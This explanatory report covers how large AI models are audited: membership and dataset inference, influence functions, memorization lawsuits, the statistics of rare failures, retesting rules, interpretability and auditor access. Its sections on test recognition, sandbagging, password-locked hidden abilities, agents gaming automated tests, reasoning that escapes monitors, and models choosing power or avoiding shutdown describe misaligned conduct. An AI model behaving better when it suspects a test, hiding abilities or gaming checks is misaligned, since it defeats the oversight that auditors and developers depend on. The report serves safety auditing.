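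*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) describes a way to test whether a model was trained on a given set of texts without retraining the model. The method combines the scores from many membership tests, learns which are informative, and checks whether the suspect texts score differently from texts that the developer could not have used. On a 12-billion-parameter model, using 1,000 texts, it correctly identified the training data in every part of The Pile that was tested. It also raised no false alarms when both groups of texts came from outside the training set.

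The method only works if the two groups are otherwise alike. A novelist might compare published chapters with unpublished drafts, but drafts are rougher and would have a higher loss even if the model had trained on neither. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that even small differences of this kind led to many false accusations. An author could also exploit this weakness by supplying drafts unlike the published work.

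That paper proposes using a language model to write the missing comparison texts. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) later tested this approach on benchmark datasets and found that it gave the right answer in only 12 of 32 cases. The software could already distinguish real text from synthetic text, which hid any effect of training. This problem largely disappeared on text from Common Crawl, where the two kinds were nearly indistinguishable.

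### Estimating which texts caused an output

Even a perfect membership test would not explain why a model gave a particular answer. The direct way to find out is to remove one document, train the model again and see what changes, but this costs a full training run for every document. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

change in loss on q ≈ (1/n) · g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here q is the output under study, z is the training example to remove, and n is the number of training examples. The gradient g is a list of the slopes of the loss on an example with respect to each of the N parameters. The Hessian, H, is an N-by-N table of how those slopes change. If the gradients for q and z point in similar directions, training on z made q more likely, and removing z would raise the loss on q. The Hessian gives more weight to directions in which the loss is nearly flat, because one example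 can move the parameters further there.

For a model with one parameter, if the two gradients are 0.2 and 0.5, H is 2 and there are 1,000 examples, removing z raises the loss on q by 0.2 × 0.5 / (2 × 1,000), or 0.00005. The table shows what each term requires for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Term | Requirement | For this model | If N doubles | If D doubles |
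|---|---|---|---|---|
| g(q) | 6N operations per token of output | 4.2 × 10¹¹ per token | Doubles | No change |
| H | N² entries | 4.9 × 10²¹ | Quadruples | No change in size |
| g(z) for all training text | 6ND operations | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Doubles | Doubles |

No computer could store this Hessian, let alone invert it, so recent methods use approximations such as EK-FAC, as *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) explains. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and replaces its part of the Hessian with much smaller tables. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, this reduces about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries to about 200 million. Calculating the gradients of the training text then takes the most computation, as much as pretraining did if all the text is included.

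In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters. To calculate fewer gradients, they either examined only training passages that shared keywords with the question or processed many questions together. For small models, the most influential passages mostly shared words with the output. For larger models, they more often shared its theme and were sometimes in another language. But influence fell nearly to zero when a passage gave the key phrases in the opposite order, which suggests that even the large models had learned some facts in only one direction.

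TrackStar, which Google researchers introduced in 2024, compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers. This let them search the whole 160-billion-token training set of an 8-billion-parameter model. The passages with the most influence on a factual answer often did not state the fact, and an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that did. But further training on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer more than training on the keyword search's passages. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that this gap between influence and factual support narrows as scale increases.

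The gap is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know where an answer came from. A passage that doesn't mention a city might still strengthen an answer about its population, because the model learned from the passage how encyclopedias present numbers. *Under the Influence* (2026) checked whether highly ranked training examples had the property under study. The examples were relevant on average, but some lacked the property, and the results varied with the property, the model's size and the approximation. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is not true of most large models.

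Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the calculation in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They slightly adjust one copy of a model to make an output more likely and another to make it less likely, then see which training texts' losses change most. This method does not need the Hessian, but it still requires running the models on every candidate text. They report better results than earlier methods but call finding the most influential data a "fundamental open problem".

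The most convincing way to check an attribution is to change the training data and see whether the model changes as predicted. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* does this for parts of a network whose function researchers understand. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes judging attribution by whether it helps developers choose better pretraining data than other methods that use the same resources. It adds that the examples that had the most influence in the past are not necessarily the best ones to use next.

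### Searching an open dataset for matching text

If the training data is public, a simple text search can answer some questions with much less computation. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes an answer from one of its OLMo models and finds long stretches of it that occur word for word in the training data. It searches trillions of tokens within seconds, using an index like the one at the back of a book, but covering sequences of any length. The index takes work to build and grows with D, but it doesn't depend on N because the search doesn't use the model's parameters.

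A match in OLMoTrace doesn't show that the passage caused the model's answer. The model might have given the same answer without the document containing it, especially if thousands of others contain the same sentence. The true source might also use different words, in which case OLMoTrace would miss it. Someone investigating a suspected planted document could use the search to find candidates quickly, then test their effect with influence functions or by retraining a small model.

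### Evidence of memorization in court

Courts have so far focused more on whether a model can reproduce a work than on how well it predicts the work. On 11 November 2025, the regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case about lyrics by nine well-known German songwriters, brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for musicians. According to *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* (Klos, 2025), both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, so GEMA did not need a membership test. They disagreed about whether the models had memorized the lyrics.

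Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports GEMA's argument that ChatGPT returned large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple questions. Using simple questions avoided the objection that an expert had forced the text out with elaborate prompts. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court was convinced that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form.

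The court treated memorizing the lyrics in the models and reproducing them in answers as separate acts of copying. German law allows some copying for text and data mining, but the court applied this exception to the preparation of training data and not to the training itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on equipment in Germany, and largely upheld GEMA's claims for information and damages. It rejected a claim that OpenAI had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at Munich's higher regional court.

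Two American rulings from 2025, Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta, went largely the other way. The judges found that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, within limits. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the plaintiffs in both cases had not shown that the models could output substantial parts of their books. The later extraction results could therefore matter in new cases, at least for works that a model has memorized.

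They may also make it harder for authors to sue as a group, because members of a class action generally have to share the same legal and factual questions, and memorization varies from book to book. Every model had memorized less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the first named plaintiff in the case against Meta, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff. Cooper and colleagues think a court could treat a model as a copy of a book like Coates's but not of one like Kadrey's.

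They also expect liability to depend on how easily users can get the model to reproduce the text. The case against the developer is stronger if a simple request produces a chapter, while a user who needs thousands of attempts may bear part of the responsibility. Developers who publish their models' parameters face an additional risk, because a court that considers the model itself a copy could treat every download as a new distribution of the book.

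## Auditing a large model

A safety audit is broader than a test of whether a model has memorized a book. An auditor independent of the developer has to establish what the model can do, how it behaves in ordinary use, and whether the developer's account of it is true.

To measure a large model's abilities, auditors set hard tasks and give the model as much help as possible, because a dangerous skill matters even if the model rarely uses it. To measure its behaviour, they need tests that resemble real use. They also need the developer's account for matters that no test of the finished model can settle, such as whether an AI agent has already caused an accident inside the company.

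### What a clean result rules out

Many safety tests check for things a model should almost never do, such as explaining how to make a chemical weapon. If the model fails each test independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate of about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%.

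| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 100 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1,000 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits, or even zero, but the tests alone can't show that. A popular chatbot can receive 100 million requests in a day or less, so an auditor who wanted to rule out even a few failures a day would have to run more tests than the chatbot gets requests in a day.

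The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the tests are a random sample of real requests and that the auditor notices every failure. Testing 3,000 rewordings of 30 questions may reveal little more than running 30 tests, and a failure rate of 9.5% is still plausible after 30 tests without a failure. If the grading software misses half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after 3,000 tests with no detected failures doubles to 0.2%.

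### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

An ordinary test records only whether the model failed. If a model refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times in 10,000, a single attempt will almost certainly miss the failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues instead estimate the probability of a bad answer to each request, and use the highest of these probabilities to predict how the model will behave when it receives many more requests.

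Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that its negative logarithm falls roughly as a power law:

−log Q(n) = a·n⁻ᵇ

They fit a and b to the ten riskiest requests in the test and extend the curve. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The negative logarithm of that chance has fallen by a third. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests, the riskiest request in 10,000 will produce a bad answer 0.2% of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 will do so 1.7% of the time. OpenAI used the same kind of curve to forecast GPT-4's coding scores, but with compute in place of the number of requests.

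The main experiment covered ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 requests for instructions on making each one. The researchers measured how likely four Anthropic models were to give a particular harmful answer. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

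Across all sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the others must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

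Jones and colleagues also tested for misaligned actions, such as a model choosing to gain power or avoid being shut down. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for different jobs and personalities, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions with each set. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not reliably predict what it does when it works freely.

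These results make small tests more informative, but only if future requests resemble the test requests. That assumption fails when an attacker changes tactics after each refusal. The experiments also extended the curve by at most a factor of 1,000, whereas predicting behavior over 100 million requests from a test of 1,000 would mean extending it by a factor of 100,000.

A model can fail many times in total even if no single request is especially risky. If each of ten million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is more than 99.99%.

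### When to test again

These figures apply only to the version of the model the auditor tested, so developers need a rule for when to test again. Several early rules used effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more computation. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase, including during training, and every three months. OpenAI's first framework, published that December, used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's, published in 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase.

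The interval between tests matters most for an ability that appears suddenly. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 1% of the time, and the success rate follows an S-curve that reaches 50% after a tenfold increase in effective compute. An auditor who tested the first model 50 times would have a 61% chance of seeing no successes. The table shows how capable the model could be by the next test, assuming that each year compute grows fourfold and methods become three times as efficient.

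| Increase in effective compute before the next test | Time to reach it | Success rate at the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 months | 4% |
| 4 times | 6.7 months | 14% |
| 6 times | 8.7 months | 27% |

Frequent tests reduce the surprise but don't eliminate it, because a steeper curve would give higher success rates at every interval. On Zero Energy, the simulated company network, OpenAI models released a few months apart went from succeeding in none of the runs to succeeding in all of them. A developer can leave a safety margin by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level, but choosing the size of that margin requires knowing how steep the curve is.

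Effective compute estimated from loss also misses advances in post-training, such as OpenAI's o1. A time limit covers such cases. The LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reports that under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, a comprehensive assessment was due once six months had passed or effective compute had grown more than fourfold. The post objects that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due, and argues for a firm commitment to at least one every six months.

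A fixed period also covers more progress as AI development speeds up. In six months, METR's time horizons grew 1.8-fold when they were doubling every seven months, and they grow 3.2-fold at the late-2026 rate.

Anthropic has since moved to regular reports. *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, a news article on version 3.0 of the policy, says the company would publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review under certain conditions. One reason for the change was growing uncertainty about when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The version in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and has rules on how to select outside reviewers and what access they get. Anthropic's list of revisions shows that it was the third version in ten weeks, so an auditor checking compliance has to state which version applied at the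 time.

The change was partly a retreat from firm promises. Anthropic described its previous policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety measures. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) thinks honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't follow in practice. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

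Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations for August, that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". The report also covers unreleased models, which matters because a company can use a model for its own research long before releasing it.

Results can fail to carry over even between two checkpoints, which are copies of the same model saved at different points in training. A further round of reinforcement learning may teach the model to use a tool it couldn't use before, or to cheat on tasks it used to attempt honestly. A fix for one failure can cause another, so 3,000 clean tests on last week's checkpoint are weaker evidence about this week's checkpoint than about the one tested. A product name is often not specific enough to identify the model tested. When readers asked which version of GPT-5 METR had tested, Sato, who worked on the evaluation, replied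 that it was gpt-5-thinking and agreed that the report should have specified this.

### Getting a model to do its best

Testers can also miss an ability the model already has. Success on a long task may depend on the wording of the prompt, the tools the model can use and the number of attempts. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability. If it is weak, the auditor reports less ability than a determined user would find.

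An Anthropic employee who helped update the company's policy commented on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that earlier tests had involved "significant under-elicitation". The employee still thought the risk was low, because the models were so far below the dangerous thresholds that better elicitation would not have taken them across. That argument was reasonable for the weaker models of 2024, but it becomes less convincing as models approach a threshold.

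Fine-tuning is one of the better checks for hidden abilities. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring the ability back without the password. The method works less well if the auditor can't produce good demonstrations, which is likely for tasks that no human can do.

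Tests can overstate an ability too. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI agent that wrote code for a small set of real software tasks. The code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

When the evidence is unclear, a developer can choose to treat a model as dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card says the company had no definitive evidence that gpt-5-thinking could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it still applied the safeguards it reserves for models that can. This precaution reduces the harm a mistake in testing could cause, but the company alone decides when to take it.

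### Models that recognize tests

Even perfect elicitation depends on the model trying to do the task. A model that recognizes a test could behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly on a dangerous task (sandbagging). Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves 2% of the time otherwise. An auditor would expect to see 6 failures in 3,000 tests, compared with 60 in 3,000 real uses.

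In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave several leading models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which came from tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Models could often tell the difference when asked, but this doesn't show that they consider the question unprompted.

The most direct evidence on size also comes from 2025, when Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues examined 15 open models from four families, with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to separate test prompts from realistic ones. The separation improved with model size, roughly as a power law. However, a classifier might be detecting the format of the prompts, since multiple-choice questions look different from ordinary requests. A clear internal difference also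 doesn't mean that the model behaves differently when tested.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports cases from the audit of a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. An auditor who read only its answers would have missed these cases. Anthropic's August Risk Report accepts that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

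The evidence that larger models recognize tests more often is fairly good for open models up to 70 billion parameters, but indirect for the leading models. A new Claude or GPT model differs from its predecessor in training as well as size, and its training data probably includes more text about AI testing, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of scale.

Auditors can make tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real use. They can also read the model's written reasoning. METR found in 2025 that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automatic monitor to detect that the model had used it. This check is getting weaker as models learn to solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is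 much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Reading a model's internal activity

If a model's words are not enough, an auditor can look at its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to explain these fully by breaking a network into understandable parts and working out how they interact. Lindsey, a team member, writes that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

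Large models are hard to audit partly because they have so many parts, and partly because a single neuron, one of the units that make up a network, often responds to several unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second model that approximates the first and then study the approximation, which can leave out something important.

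Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata blames the confusing neurons on design flaws in early networks and on weak tools. In an image network with those flaws corrected, but with the same size and training data, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata thinks, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters. If so, size is less of an obstacle than many people assumed, but an auditor who knew what each neuron responds to would still have to work out how millions of them together produce a decision.

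Partial tools are already useful. The method that revealed Claude's unspoken awareness of tests uses two copies of the model under study. One turns activations into a short English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activations accurately, so the description has to carry information about them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the tool on a deliberately misaligned model. AI agents with the tool did better at finding the problem than agents without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. However, the tool's training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so a description can be convincing but wrong. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

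Lindsey writes that Anthropic now bases monitors for its deployed models on tools of this kind, but that the tools aren't reliable enough to be the main defence. In an audit, they are probably most useful for finding leads. For example, a description that mentions a test gives the auditor a reason to change the scenario and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Queries, weights and training records

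All of these methods depend on what the developer lets the auditor see. The most limited arrangement is query access, in which the auditor sends inputs and reads the outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least this. Query access produces direct evidence about the actual system, works the same way for any design, and carries fewer risks than deeper access.

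Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, agree that queries are useful but argue they leave too much hidden. With access to the weights, an auditor can fine-tune the model, read its activations and calculate which changes to an input would make a failure more likely, which is much faster than finding such inputs by trial and error. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see how the developer trained and deployed the model, including the code, data and internal test results.

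| Access | What it adds | What an auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Measured abilities and failure rates | Very rare failures, hidden abilities |
| Written reasoning and token probabilities | Signs of cheating or sandbagging, probabilities too low to measure by repetition | Reasoning that the model doesn't write down |
| Weights | Fine-tuning, activations, efficient searches for failures | What happened in training and inside the company |
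| Training and deployment records | Checks on the developer's account | Events that nobody recorded or disclosed |

To find a backdoor, an auditor with only query access would have to guess the trigger phrase. An auditor with the weights could look for unusual activity inside the model or search for inputs that produce strange outputs, though neither is certain to work. An auditor who also had the training data could search it for the planted documents.

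Deeper access becomes more expensive as models grow. Just loading Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Fine-tuning would take several times as much memory. Few independent groups could therefore study this model thoroughly, even though anyone can download it.

Even limited access to a developer's staff and records can strengthen a test based on queries. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR tested the model, had an AI system review its written reasoning and sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. The reasoning showed many cases of cheating, but it also helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that neither the measured abilities nor the monitoring results were misleading. Only the developer would know, for instance,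 if training had punished a model for writing about cheating, in which case the absence of such writing would prove little.

The checklist takes little effort, but METR had to trust the answers. OpenAI also had some control over what the public saw. Sato writes that METR removed the checklist's exact wording, some longer extracts of reasoning and some context about an interim report from the published version, and that the removals did not affect METR's conclusions. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

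METR has since proposed looking further inside companies through three investigations, which it describes in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. One would examine a developer's internal incidents and whether training may have hidden signs of worse problems, another whether its AI agents could do serious harm without being caught, and the third how much AI is speeding up its research. Anthropic's plan to place outside evaluators in the company covers similar topics. In a September essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged why such access matters, writing that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

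### Inspectors in the EU and auditors in the United States

Most outside tests have depended on the developer's cooperation. Of the 15 evaluation reports on METR's list, 12 were produced in partnership with the developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Alibaba models with public weights.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to evaluate a general-purpose model, either to judge compliance when a company's documents aren't enough or to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It can fine a company that refuses access.

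The Commission may not have enough staff to use these powers often. The safety unit of its AI Office reportedly has 36 people, roughly one for each model that Epoch AI had counted above the systemic-risk threshold by June 2025. Outside experts could help, but many people with the right skills work for the companies or recently did. For most models, the Commission will probably have to rely on documents and save its own tests for the cases that look most serious.

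The United States has taken a voluntary approach. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that set no deadlines. On 3 December, they agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce internal controls. One purpose of the controls is to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post.

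Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then, each company will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and the first results could come after it has released another model or two.

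The value of these audits will also depend on who pays for them. An auditor chosen and paid by the company it examines has a reason to avoid findings that could lose it the next contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses the risks of this arrangement and possible alternatives. METR refuses payment for its evaluations but accepts free access and computing credits from companies, so it still depends on their goodwill. Under the EU's rules, the Commission appoints the experts, which gives the company less influence over them.

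### Developers' concerns about security and cost

The most serious objection to deep access is that it makes theft easier. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of a training run that may have cost more than $100 million, and can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. Each outside organization with a copy gives thieves another target. Training records also contain trade secrets, and a detailed report of how auditors obtained dangerous answers could help attackers obtain them too.

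Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can use the weights without taking a copy, either by running tests through a special interface on the developer's computers or by working in a secure room at the company under a strict contract. Auditors of banks and other businesses already handle confidential information in similar ways. Auditors can leave dangerous details out of the report, as long as they state what kind of material is missing and whether the omission affects the conclusions.

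Auditing a model on the developer's computers through a restrictive interface helps protect the weights from theft, but it can weaken the audit. The company may be able to see which tests the auditor runs and could train the next model to pass them. The interface may also block the tests that matter most. An auditor could keep some tests secret by running them on an independently managed system, but then the weights would have to leave the company. For the most capable models, the danger of theft probably justifies keeping the weights in place and accepting a less independent test.

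The cost of testing depends mainly on the type of test. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, three million short exchanges of 1,000 tokens each would cost $30,000. If none of them failed, this would rule out a failure rate above one in a million. Testing agents that work for hours is far more expensive. The successful Zero Energy runs with GPT-6.2 Astra had a median cost of $168, so 3,000 such runs would cost about $500,000 and three million would cost about $500 million. No auditor could establish by repetition alone that an agent almost never fails on such tasks, so auditing also requires forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues, and monitoring after release.

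Companies also worry about delay, since they can lose their lead over a competitor in a few weeks. Auditors can shorten the wait by starting on earlier checkpoints and repeating only the most important tests on the final version, but the earlier results may not carry over. A rule that applied to all the leading developers would reduce the competitive disadvantage, because each would wait about as long as the others. Small companies would find the fixed costs harder to bear, which is an argument for requiring full audits only above a threshold of compute, spending or measured ability.
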